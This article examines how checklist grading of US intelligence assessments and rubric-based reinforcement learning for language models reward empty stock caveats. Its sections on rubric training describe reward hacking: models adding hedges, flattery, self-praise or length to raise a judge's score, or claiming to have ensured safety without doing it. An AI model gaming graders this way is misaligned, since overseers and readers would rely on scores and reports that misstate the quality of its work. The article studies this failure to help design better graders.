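# How Rubric Grading Rewards Formulaic Hedges in AI Intelligence Analysis

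## How a checklist grades an intelligence assessment

An analytic product is a finished written assessment that an intelligence service gives to a decision-maker, such as a minister or a military commander. It usually addresses something no outsider knows for certain, such as whether a neighboring country is building a weapon, why troops have moved, or who ordered an attack. The writers have only partial evidence, so the reader needs to know how much is missing. Over the past two decades, the United States has written standards to meet that need, and reviewers grade products against them. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, have adopted a similar form of grading to train their systems.

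A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or marks it as uncertain. In both uses, a grader who records only whether a hedge is present gives full credit to a stock caveat, a hedge so general that it would fit almost any analytic product.

### The nine tradecraft standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees analysis across the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of politics and timely, and must draw on all available sources. It must also follow nine tradecraft standards, "tradecraft" being the profession's word for its working methods. Analysts know the nine by one-word names, which Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, sets beside the official wording. In plain words they are:

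1. Sourcing: describe the sources, data and methods, and say how good and how credible they are.
2. Uncertainty: say how likely the event is, how confident the analyst is, and why.
3. Distinguishing: keep reported information apart from the analyst's own assumptions and judgments.
4. Alternatives: name other explanations or outcomes and weigh them.
5. Relevance: address what the decision-maker needs to know and what follows from it.
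6. Logic: put the main message first and support it with evidence and coherent reasoning.
7. Consistency: say whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and why.
8. Accuracy: make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows, and do not dodge hard ones.
9. Visual: use maps, charts or pictures where they make the point clearer.

Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of US analysis from 2005, holds that most of the requirements repackaged long-standing practice. In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), he is also frank about how unwelcome the reform was. The larger change was that reviewers now checked whether analysts met the requirements. In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of finished products. The review criteria, now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, include whether products "properly caveat and express uncertainties."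 ODNI's reviewers grade products on each standard using a four-point scale, and every agency must also run its own evaluation program. At the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, editors turned ODNI's grading scheme into a checklist and used it to label their corrections, according to Bishop.

The grades may also affect analysts' careers. In 2022 Congress told the heads of analysis to report how compliance with ICD 203 counts toward analysts' merit pay, bonuses and promotions.

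### Why analysts write caveats, alternatives and source notes

The standards owe much to an intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, US agencies told policymakers in a joint estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program and had biological and chemical weapons. After the invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear program, no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. A presidential commission reviewed the documents and published its findings in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report.

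The commission blamed the analysts for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had for their suspicions about Iraq. It did not fault them for being suspicious, since Iraq had used such weapons before and had hidden programs from inspectors. The purpose of a caveat is to show readers how far they can rely on a judgment.

A shipment of aluminum tubes bound for Iraq shows why an assessment should consider alternative explanations. Most agencies believed that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and they treated Iraq's statement that they were for rockets as a cover story. If analysts had needed to write out the rocket explanation and weigh it, they would have found it harder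 to dismiss.

Virtually all of the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from an informant code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Source notes address this problem by showing readers when a judgment depends on one informant, so they can ask who has checked the informant's claims. The commission also found that repeated reports in the president's daily briefing seemed to add confirmation even when they all came from the same source.

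The 2002 estimate did, however, attach "moderate confidence" to its nuclear judgment, so a grader who asked only whether the text stated uncertainty would have passed it.

### Rubrics, judges and rewards

A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, for grading a text. The grader is increasingly a language model, called a judge when used this way. The alternative is holistic grading, in which the grader gives the text as a whole a single mark without using a list.

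In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm makes high-reward outputs more likely in future. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check medical advice or an essay in the same way, so rubric-based training uses the judge's rubric score as the reward.

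*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an early account of how to train a model with rubrics. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as Essential, Important or Optional. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to each question. A judge scored the answers against the rubric, and the algorithm shifted the model toward the higher-scoring ones. On a test of medical conversations, the best version scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than a model rewarded with a single score from 1 to 10. This gives developers good reason to prefer rubrics to a single unexplained score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites technical reports on commercial-scale models, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5,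 that describe rubric-like criteria in training.

The arithmetic is simple. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, positive for something the text should have and negative for something it should not. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion describes the text and $g_k = 0$ if it does not. The reward is then

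$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

The score is the total weight of the positive criteria that the text meets and the negative criteria that it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Minus signs are ignored in both totals, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

Whether a criterion is based on presence or absence matters as much as whether its weight is positive or negative. A presence-based criterion is met when the text contains something, such as a caveat or a source note. An absence-based criterion requires the text to be free of a fault, such as a false claim or irrelevant material. Rubric writers can phrase an absence-based criterion as "contains misinformation" with a negative weight or "avoids misinformation" with a positive one. Presence-based criteria carry about nine-tenths of the weight in the rubrics that Mahmoud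 and colleagues analyzed.

### Two assessments of one event

An invented case shows what this arithmetic can do to an intelligence assessment. Varenia, a coastal state, has a quarrel with its neighbor over the island of Osk. On Tuesday night eleven Varenian warships leave the port of Sella. The neighbor's defense minister must decide whether to recall sailors from leave, and wants to know what the ships are for. Analyst A writes:

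> Varenia is likely preparing to blockade Osk. This judgment carries some uncertainty, as information is incomplete and the situation may change. Other explanations, including routine activity, remain possible. The assessment draws on several sources of varying reliability.

Analyst B writes:

> Varenia is likely preparing to blockade Osk. Eleven warships left Sella on Tuesday night with two supply ships, enough to keep them at sea for weeks. Cloud hid the ammunition pier, so we do not know whether the ships took on shells and missiles. If they did not, they probably left harbor to ride out Thursday's storm instead, and will be back by Saturday.

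The judge has a rubric of four presence-based criteria and applies each of them correctly.

| Criterion | Weight | Assessment A | Assessment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives an alternative | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contains a source note | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes a clear judgment | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 8 |

All four weights are positive, so the second sum in the formula is zero. Assessment A earns 10/10, a reward of 1.0, and Assessment B earns 8/10, or 0.8.

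The minister would rank them the other way. Both analysts write "likely," which in ICD 203 means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and the minister learns nothing else from Assessment A. Everything after its first sentence could appear unchanged in an assessment of a coup or a failed harvest. Assessment B gives the minister the same probability, the evidence for it, and the one missing fact that could overturn it. The minister can order another look at the pier when the cloud clears, and will know which explanation to believe if the ships return on Saturday.

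Assessment B deserves to lose some points because its author never explains who counted the ships or how the supply ships were identified. Curveball showed that such details are not a formality. But Assessment A's source note would not have exposed Curveball either, because "several sources of varying reliability" is true of nearly every intelligence assessment.

Assessment A would also fail under a careful reading of the directive. The uncertainty standard asks analysts to note the causes of their uncertainty and explain how it affects the analysis. The alternatives standard asks them to assess other hypotheses and identify the signs that would make one more or less likely. ODNI even warns against "boilerplate language," though only under the standard on consistency with earlier judgments. The problem arises when someone shortens a paragraph of the directive into a yes-or-no question. There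 are decent reasons to do this. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up, though also coarse.

An absence-based criterion would not necessarily help. Suppose the rubric also contains "makes a false statement about the fleet," with weight −2, and neither analyst has made one. Each gains two points out of a new total of twelve, so Assessment A stays at 1.0 and Assessment B rises to 0.83. A blank page, which contains no false statements, would now earn 2/12. (Some versions of the formula subtract points for faults instead of paying for their absence, and there the blank page earns nothing.)

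### From a bad grade to a bad habit

One misgraded assessment does little harm, but training repeats the grading thousands of times and updates the model after each round. If a model drafts sixteen assessments of the Varenian fleet, and the drafts that resemble Assessment A outscore those that resemble Assessment B, the algorithm makes A's phrases more likely next time. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving the quality it stands for, or even while harming it. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the phrases only have to appear in some drafts and score well.

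Stock caveats also take little effort to write. A model can append one to any assessment, whereas raising the doubt about the ammunition pier takes knowledge of the case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training on medical questions, points out that a weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard it is to meet. The study tested this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it. Mentioning an alternative in an intelligence assessment without weighing it is much like naming an item without analyzing it.

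Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for the general pattern in which a text satisfies the literal wording of a criterion but not its meaning. For example, a model may write that it has ensured safety without doing anything to ensure it. Shan and Shao present the idea as their synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Flattery, self-praise and sheer length are other known exploits, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

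It is less clear whether human analysts drift the same way. They have careers to think of, but their colleagues, editors and readers can object to an empty sentence. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece, warns that tradecraft may turn into a "performative" exercise, but offers no measurements. Bishop reports that defenders of the standards and many of their critics agree that the standards have improved the weakest analysis, though not necessarily the best. One would expect roughly that from a checklist, since it catches analysts who forget to mention uncertainty at all.

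### Three faults behind a wrong score

A text like Assessment A may receive full marks because of the judge, the wording of a criterion, or what the checklist omits.

Judge error occurs when the judge misapplies a sound criterion, and the obvious remedy is a better judge. For example, if the rubric had required that an assessment "names the specific cause of the uncertainty," the judge would be wrong to pass Assessment A for mentioning incomplete information. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such errors by having three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubric and counting the points that none of them awards.

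The problem in the invented case is the criterion "States uncertainty." Assessment A does state uncertainty, so even a perfect judge has to give it the three points. A better judge can't fix a criterion that tests for the wrong thing, so the criterion has to be rewritten.

A rubric can also omit something important even when every criterion on it is sound. No item in the four-item rubric concerns whether Varenia really intends a blockade or whether the minister can act on the text. Omissions are hard to fix because, as Mahmoud and colleagues observe, a rubric writer can list the facts and disclaimers that should appear but can hardly list every way an answer might mislead. The problem is worst for general-purpose lists. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model on one fixed set of generic criteria for all questions, it did worse than models trained on criteria written for each question,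 because the generic set missed what the particular question required. The nine tradecraft standards are also a fixed set, and while a human reviewer who knows the region can consider what they omit, the formula counts only what is on the list.

Mahmoud and colleagues treat badly worded criteria and missing criteria together, as limits of rubric design. The two problems are worth separating because rewording a criterion does not help when no criterion covers the matter at all.

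Adding up the points can also distort the result, even when the judge makes no mistake and the decisive criterion is on the list. If the four-item rubric gains a fifth criterion, "names the doubt that could reverse the judgment," worth 3 points, Assessment B leads by 11 points to 10 out of 13. But if the rubric also gains two easy items worth 2 points each, a definition of "likely" and a mention of earlier reports, and Analyst A adds a sentence for each, Assessment A wins again, by 14 to 11 out of 17, because the 4 easy points outweigh the 3 it missed. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on such a sum lowered the model's marks on separate criteria written by physicians. Grouping the training criteria, so that none in a group earned credit unless all were met, recovered a third of that loss without any change to their wording.

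## Fifteen human raters apply the US analytic standards

In the Varenian example, the judge could only pass or fail each item. ODNI's reviewers grade how well a product meets each standard, have pages of guidance, and can notice when a caveat is empty. If people with those advantages still reward empty caveats, the problem is not limited to language models. The fullest public evidence comes from an experiment in which fifteen people graded 64 intelligence reports with a lightly edited version of ODNI's rating scale.

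### The official rating scale

The scale is not public, and outsiders know it mainly through researchers who have worked with it. One of them is Tim van Gelder of SWARM, a University of Melbourne project that built software for group reasoning and was funded by the US intelligence agencies' research arm. In *What might an alternative to the ODNI Rating Scale be like* (2019), he calls the scale a "positive" method because a product earns credit for each standard it meets. Its criteria are therefore presence-based, though they allow for degrees.

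The document is 26 pages long, according to a companion post by van Gelder. For each standard, it contains a definition, a page or so of guidance and short instructions for grading a product Poor (0), Fair (1), Good (2) or Excellent (3). Two raters agree on the product's grades, and a third checks their work. They also write comments explaining each grade and make allowances for the product's length, purpose and deadline.

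The accuracy standard has its own levels, which are Unclear, Conditioned and Unconditioned. Raters reading a new assessment can't know whether Varenia will blockade Osk, so these levels describe how the analyst stated the judgment. A clear prediction that later proves wrong could still earn the top level.

The latest publicly known version dates from November 2015, and Bishop was still citing it in 2024. ODNI has since amended ICD 203 to require annual training and to give more independence to its ombuds, who hears complaints about bias and political pressure. Neither amendment changes the nine standards. In December 2025 Congress repealed the requirement for annual briefings on the results of the product reviews but kept the reviews, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

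More changes may follow. ODNI's archived index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still lists ICD 203, under a notice that all such policies are "under review for compliance with Executive direction." In October 2026 a trade newsletter reported that ODNI's head of analysis was gaining authority within an office that was losing influence (Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026)), but neither this nor the review amounts to a new scale.

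### The Melbourne experiment

SWARM researchers and colleagues at several universities published the experiment in January 2019. The 64 reports came from tests of the project's software. The writers included members of the software team, junior analysts from an intelligence organization and people who had answered Facebook advertisements. They had worked on four invented intelligence problems, each with all the information needed to solve it.

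The fifteen raters had completed or were studying for higher degrees in the humanities, mostly doctorates, and had experience marking essays. None had used the scale before. In a two-hour training session, they read it, graded sample reports in groups of three, and argued over the differences until everyone agreed on how to apply the criteria. Each rater then graded all 64 reports alone, in random order, over four supervised days.

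The researchers left out the standard on consistency with earlier judgments, because the invented problems had no earlier judgments. They added up the marks on the other eight to get a total out of 31. (That maximum implies levels numbered from 1, with seven criteria worth up to 4 points and accuracy worth up to 3. The published description numbers them from 0, which would make the maximum 23. The agreement between raters is the same either way, since the change moves every total by 8 points.)

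### How closely the raters agreed

Two reports can receive different totals because one is better, because one had a harsher rater, or because a rater took an unusual view of one of them. The intra-class correlation, or ICC, is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports:

$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{reports}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{other}}}$$

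Each $\sigma^2$ is a variance, a measure of spread. An ICC of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means that a score depends almost entirely on who gave it. If $k$ raters grade each report and someone averages their scores, the two unwanted terms shrink by a factor of $k$, which gives

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\cdot \text{ICC}_1}$$

The results were as follows, with the labels that researchers conventionally attach to such values.

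| Raters averaged | ICC | 95% confidence interval | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268 to 0.495 | Poor |
| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196 to 0.799 | Fair |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416 to 0.800 | Good |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846 to 0.936 | Excellent |

With a single rater, only a little over a third (0.366) of the variation in scores reflected differences between the reports. Putting 0.366 into the second formula gives about 0.90 for fifteen raters, which matches the observed value, and 0.63 for three. The researchers' figure for three is slightly lower because they averaged it over every possible trio.

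They concluded that at least three people should grade each product. ODNI's procedure already involves three, but its raters confer, whereas the experiment averaged independent scores. Dropping the criterion on maps and charts raised the figure for three raters to 0.759, almost as high as the 0.768 for six raters using all eight criteria.

None of this shows that the raters rewarded the right things. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but preserves habits the raters share. If all fifteen give credit for a source note that identifies no source, their average score will reliably include that credit. Empty phrases may even help raters agree, since it is easier to judge whether a caveat is present than whether it is any good.

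It is also unclear how the figures would carry over to ODNI. Its reviewers might agree with each other more than novices do because they know intelligence work, or less because real problems are messier than puzzles that come with all the necessary information. The researchers did not guess which effect would be larger.

### Accuracy goes its own way

The researchers also examined whether the eight criteria measured one underlying quality. They used Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises toward 1 as the marks on different criteria move together. Alpha averaged 0.606, which is usually considered questionable. Accuracy and visuals correlated only weakly with the other criteria. Alpha rose to 0.64 without accuracy, 0.66 without visuals, and 0.71 without either.

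The result doesn't show that good tradecraft has little to do with being right. The accuracy criterion concerned how clearly a report stated its judgment, and the researchers never compared the grades with the correct answers to the puzzles. They also calculated alpha separately for each report, so it mostly reflects whether a rater who was generous on one criterion was generous on the others.

The weak correlation suggests a problem with the total. Removing accuracy, the standard that requires analysts not to dodge hard judgments, would make the scale more consistent, but the total would then cover only the other standards.

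### "Box-ticking" and "unfair penalization"

After the grading, the raters filled in a questionnaire and took part in a three-hour group discussion. Two researchers sorted the transcript into themes. One theme, which they named "box-ticking," was that raters felt the scale gave marks for including an element, whatever its quality. One rater complained that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information." Another described a report with very weak evidence for its claim, which a box-ticker could rate Good but a rater who cared about quality might rate Poor.

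That is a two-level gap on a four-level scale for the same text. Some of the disagreement behind the ICC of 0.366 may therefore have been between raters who checked whether an element was present and raters who judged how good it was. Averaging their marks would give weak evidence a middling grade.

Fatigue may have contributed, as the raters had to rate about sixteen reports a day. Van Gelder illustrates the temptation with the standard on distinguishing information from assumptions. To apply it properly, a rater has to work out what the analyst is assuming, which can be hard. A tired or bored rater may just check that the report separates the two somewhere, and give higher marks the more often it does.

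The complaint most relevant to hedging came under the heading "unfair penalization." One rater said that a report that stated a probability with no explanation received Fair, while a report that gave a wrong explanation lost marks, so it was safer to leave the explanation out.

To see how strong that incentive could be, suppose that a bad explanation is rated Poor (0 points), no explanation Fair (1) and a sound explanation Good (2). An analyst who explains nothing gets 1 point. An analyst who tries to explain, and has a probability $p$ of satisfying the rater, can expect $2p$ points, so trying raises the expected score only if $p$ is greater than one half. If a sound explanation were rated Excellent (3), that threshold would fall to one third. $p$ is likely to be lower for harder questions, which are the ones where a decision-maker most needs to see the reasoning.

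The penalty is defensible because a wrong explanation can mislead readers, but readers can also correct one. If Analyst B had overestimated how long two supply ships could keep the fleet at sea, the minister's naval staff could have pointed that out, whereas Assessment A's remark that "information is incomplete" gives them nothing to check.

The two complaints also reinforce each other. If raters reward the mere presence of a caveat and penalize a specific explanation that goes wrong, a stock caveat is the best choice for a cautious analyst because it contains nothing specific enough to be wrong. The researchers similarly warned that such grading could encourage conservative analysis at the expense of appropriate risk-taking, especially where analysts already feel pressure to fit a preferred narrative.

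This is still testimony, and the part about probabilities comes from one rater. Nobody counted how often this happened or tested whether adding stock caveats raised reports' scores. The same rater said the unexplained probability earned only Fair, so it fared worse on the official scale than Assessment A did on the invented four-item rubric.

Raters reported other problems with the wording. Some could not tell Fair from Good when a report had more than one sentence on a point but less than a thorough discussion. One recalled a report that did not address the question at all but still scored very well because its main message was clear.

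### How the scale compares with expert grades

Three members of the team had already tested the scale in a different way, with a more favorable result. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, identify three assumptions behind ICD 203: that different evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. They tested the first two on postgraduate students in London, again using reports on invented problems.

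Members of the SWARM project, who knew the problems well, had already graded the same reports holistically, giving each a score from 0 to 100 for overall quality. They agreed closely, with an ICC of 0.794 for three graders, so the study treated their average scores as the expert benchmark.

In the first experiment, 41 students graded 27 reports, with three students per report, after about half an hour with the scale. Their ICC was 0.294, and their scores correlated with the expert grades at 0.293. In the second experiment, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups, agreeing on how to grade a practice report. They then worked alone on 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first experiment. The ICC rose to 0.612 and the correlation with the expert grades to 0.614.

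That correlation supports the scale. After less than an hour of practice, novices who followed its criteria ranked reports much as experienced readers did when judging them as a whole. Scores based on form alone would probably not have matched the experienced readers' rankings, unless form and substance were correlated in these reports.

The people who wrote the reports were trying to solve puzzles and had no particular reason to write for the ODNI scale. Among such writers, those who discuss alternatives at length have often thought about them. That link between discussion and thought could weaken once writers know what earns marks. US analysts do know. According to Bishop, ODNI has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards, to be worn on a lanyard. Bishop also reports that grades have risen steadily over the years, which could reflect better analysis, greater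 skill at writing for the scale, or both.

The improvement in agreement is uncertain. The value of 0.612 is based on ten reports, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.101 to 0.894. The students who graded a given report had also just practiced together, so part of their agreement may reflect a view they had formed as a group. Marcoci and colleagues found that practice barely changed the reliability of a student grading alone.

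With practice, students agreed more closely on uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visuals, but they still disagreed substantially on sources, accuracy and logic. They may have learned to recognize the usual signs of uncertainty and alternatives, or to judge them better, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

Marcoci and colleagues left the third assumption, that good reasoning is linked to accurate judgment, for later work to test. Neither study therefore shows that a highly graded report is more likely to be right.

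### Subtracting, requiring and multiplying

Van Gelder doubts that the scale reliably separates adherence to the standards from the appearance of it, partly because of how the marks may be totaled. ODNI's guidance does not mention adding them up, and van Gelder does not know whether ODNI does so, but expects managers to want a single number. Simply adding the marks would make every standard optional, so a report with glaring errors of logic could still score highly.

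One remedy is to set minimum marks, an idea van Gelder credits to Mark Burgman, a co-author of both studies. For example, a product might count as Excellent overall only if it is Excellent on logic and at least Good on everything else. Another remedy is to multiply the marks, so that a zero on any standard makes the total zero. The table applies these methods to four invented reports, using the eight standards that have numbered levels.

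| Report | Sum (maximum 24) | Excellent under the rule? | Product (maximum 6,561) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor on logic, Excellent on the rest | 21 | No | 0 |
| Poor on visuals, Excellent on the rest | 21 | No | 0 |
| Excellent on logic, Good on the rest | 17 | Yes | 384 |
| Good on everything | 16 | No | 256 |

Adding the scores places the illogical report well above the two sound ones, and both alternatives correct that. But van Gelder points out that multiplying them also gives zero to an otherwise excellent report that lacks a chart. Someone still has to decide which standards are essential, and these may differ between a warning written overnight and a long study.

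In the London experiments, Marcoci and colleagues tried adding up the points and also tried a system in which a report reached each overall level only if it had at least a specified mark on every criterion. After practice, the correlation with the expert grades was 0.512 under this second system, against 0.614 for simple addition. Without practice, the three students' agreement fell to about zero. A likely reason is that one unusually low mark can decide the overall level under such a rule, while in a sum the other marks dilute it. The experiments used small samples and tested only one set of minimums, so they don't rule out a better design.

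No method of combining marks can correct a wrong mark. If a rater gives a stock caveat Excellent for uncertainty, the sum, the rule and the product all use that mark.

A more radical proposal would have raters look for faults instead of virtues. In the "Flaws" method, which van Gelder credits to a colleague, Ashley Barnett, a product starts with full merit and loses some for each fault, depending on how serious it is. The rater must describe each fault and, where possible, show where it occurs. One fatal flaw makes the overall grade Poor. Raters could work faster because they would no longer need to verify every virtue, and the analyst would receive a list of things to fix.

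These absence-based criteria would stop rewarding analysts for headings and set phrases. Their weakness, as with the blank page in the Varenian example, is that a text that commits to little has few visible faults. A rater could attack several claims in Assessment B but almost none in Assessment A. Unless the list of faults includes omissions, such as failing to say what causes the uncertainty, the method could make the unfair penalty worse. Van Gelder's group was still at an early stage and did not present the method as a full replacement for ODNI's scale.

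### The standards in military intelligence

The experiments assume trained raters and regular grading. Military intelligence had less of both during the pandemic, as *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) documents. For that report, the Defense Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), examined the intelligence centers of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps, along with US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks.

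All four had programs for applying ICD 203. The three service centers kept their evaluation boards, the panels that grade finished products, but convened them less often. Cyber Command was not required to hold such boards and held none from March 2020 through March 2023. There was no required minimum number or percentage of products to review. The number each center graded is redacted in the public version of the evaluation.

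Newly hired civilian and military analysts at the three centers, and military analysts at Cyber Command, did not receive training in the tradecraft standards. The pandemic was only part of the reason. Navy personnel said that new arrivals had never learned the standards and that their center had no guaranteed places on the Defense Intelligence Agency's ten-day course. The Marine Corps center ran a pilot course in 2022 but concluded that it lacked the resources to continue it.

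DoD OIG recommended that senior analysts and staff who review junior colleagues' work also receive training in ICD 203, and defense officials agreed. In the London results, students who had only read the scale matched the expert grades poorly, which suggests that such training matters.

The inspectors checked whether reviews and training took place, not whether the reviews rewarded substance. Their findings still bear on how much the grades can influence analysts. Where boards meet rarely and review only some products, an analyst may go a long time without a formal grade and has little chance to learn which phrases raters like.

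## Software that checks analytic reports against tradecraft standards

A program could grade every product, no matter how rarely the evaluation boards meet. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) plans something similar. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, told a conference that the agency would build AI "coworkers" into analysts' software. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, these tools will help write an assessment's main conclusions, make the prose clearer and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards."

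Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no humans were involved in writing it, while Defense One reports only that AI generated it. Government Executive (2026) adds that humans will remain in the process when the AI coworkers are used. Ellis expects these coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

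None of these accounts explains how the software will compare a draft with the standards. It might answer yes or no for each standard, apply ODNI's four levels with their pages of guidance, or only write comments in the margin. The accounts also don't say what the first report was about, who read it before it went out, or whether anyone graded it.

The checking method can encourage formulaic hedges even if the CIA never trains a model on the results. If the software flags a draft for stating no uncertainty, and the flag disappears when the analyst adds that "information is incomplete," the analyst learns that the phrase passes and will probably include it unprompted next time. A program that both drafts and checks reports could go through the same cycle in seconds.

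Later, in June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe promised to take "smart risks" with AI and said that good intelligence would always require good judgment. The published speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), contains nothing about the tradecraft comparison.

### What two of the standards would demand of a machine

In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard, asked whether a generative AI tool could meet the standards. McMahon chose the standards on distinguishing information from judgment and on analyzing alternatives because they looked easiest to test with a simple tool and a small set of documents. The paper sets out what a tool would have to do and recommends an experiment, but reports no model output.

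To meet the standard on distinguishing information from judgment, the tool would have to cite documents that the analyst can open, mark quotations as quotations, and separate facts from descriptions that interpret them. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team following a suspected spy. The team reports that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. Saying that the suspect drove "evasively" is a judgment. The tool may make that judgment, but it must also show the facts and cite a source on what counter-surveillance driving looks like. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the tool must revise its conclusion.

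To meet the standard on alternatives, the tool would have to offer a plausible second explanation, state the assumptions behind it, and explain why it is less persuasive than the main judgment. Assessment A would fail because it mentions "routine activity" without elaborating.

The paper's sample prompt is much less demanding than these requirements. Its instruction is to "distinguish between information in the library, your assumptions, and your judgment(s)." A model could comply by putting three headings above three paragraphs. One of the Melbourne raters complained that the ODNI scale rewarded roughly this. A checker built from the prompt would have the same weakness, whereas one built from the full requirements would need to open the cited documents and check whether they support the text.

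McMahon concluded that tools might well meet the standards, but that the human analyst must remain responsible for the analysis. The paper proposed new wording for ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. It cited studies in which office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own.

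The paper now seems dated. At the time, officials were saying that AI would not replace analysts "anytime soon," but by April 2026 the CIA had announced a machine-written report.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from the intelligence staff of the Air Force's 55th Wing, asks how to verify that a language model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. The staff want to use models because they can summarize a long file almost at once. But they note that a model may invent sources or give different answers to identical inputs, and that nobody would trust a human analyst who did the same. Traceability is the easiest of the three standards to automate because a program can follow a citation, while it has nothing comparable to look up when checking objectivity.

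### A grader for security reports

The most detailed public account of such a checker comes from cybersecurity, where a team called a security operations center watches an organization's networks for attacks. When monitoring software raises an alert, an analyst investigates and reports whether the cause was an attack or something harmless, such as maintenance. As in intelligence, the evidence is incomplete, and a manager has to decide how much to rely on the conclusion.

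Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built MESSALA, a grader for these reports, at Panasonic. They based its checklist on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organizations. Most of the organizations had no written criteria for a good report, but the experienced practitioners wanted similar things, including a clear conclusion and reasoning that an outsider could follow. They complained that reports often failed to show how the writer had examined other explanations, such as a false alarm. Several checklist items closely resemble the tradecraft standards. One requires evidence for each observation, along with its source and how the analyst obtained it.

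A language model that had only the checklist produced feedback that practitioners called superficial. Okada and colleagues therefore made the judge read each report in two ways:

1. In the high-level check, the judge receives the report and a checklist item, and gives a score from 1 to 5.
2. Separately, the judge rewrites the item as a set of confirmation points specific to that report, following written guidance on what experienced analysts look for.
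3. The judge scores the report against those points.
4. The judge then sees the high-level result, reconsiders, and issues a final score with comments.

In one of their examples, staff at a building replaced a device, and the new one set off an alert that day by contacting three others. The report attributed the alert to maintenance. The relevant checklist item is whether a report that attributes an alert to normal operations explains why. The report scored 5 out of 5 on the high-level check because it gave an explanation. The more detailed confirmation points covered what the maintenance consisted of, whether its timing matched the traffic, whether other devices behaved the same way, and why such work would produce those kinds of messages. Judged on these points, the explanation was too general because it never tied a particular task to a particular message.

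The guidance comes close to prohibiting stock caveats. Under it, the judge should treat phrases such as "possibly operational" as insufficient without supporting evidence, such as logs or records of changes, and give a low score to an untested explanation of this kind. By this standard, Assessment A's "routine activity" would score poorly until the analyst named the activity and checked the dates. For basic facts, such as when the alert occurred, the judge only has to check that they are present, which is sensible because a report either includes the time or omits it.

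### How closely it matched the practitioners

The researchers compared the judge's scores with practitioners' scores on 755 items from 50 reports, 40 of them real and 10 written by a language model. The table shows two measures for each model they used as the judge. Rank correlation is 1 when the judge puts the items in the same order as the practitioners and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, in points on the five-point scale.

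| Model used as judge | Rank correlation, high-level check | Rank correlation, MESSALA | Typical error, high-level check | Typical error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
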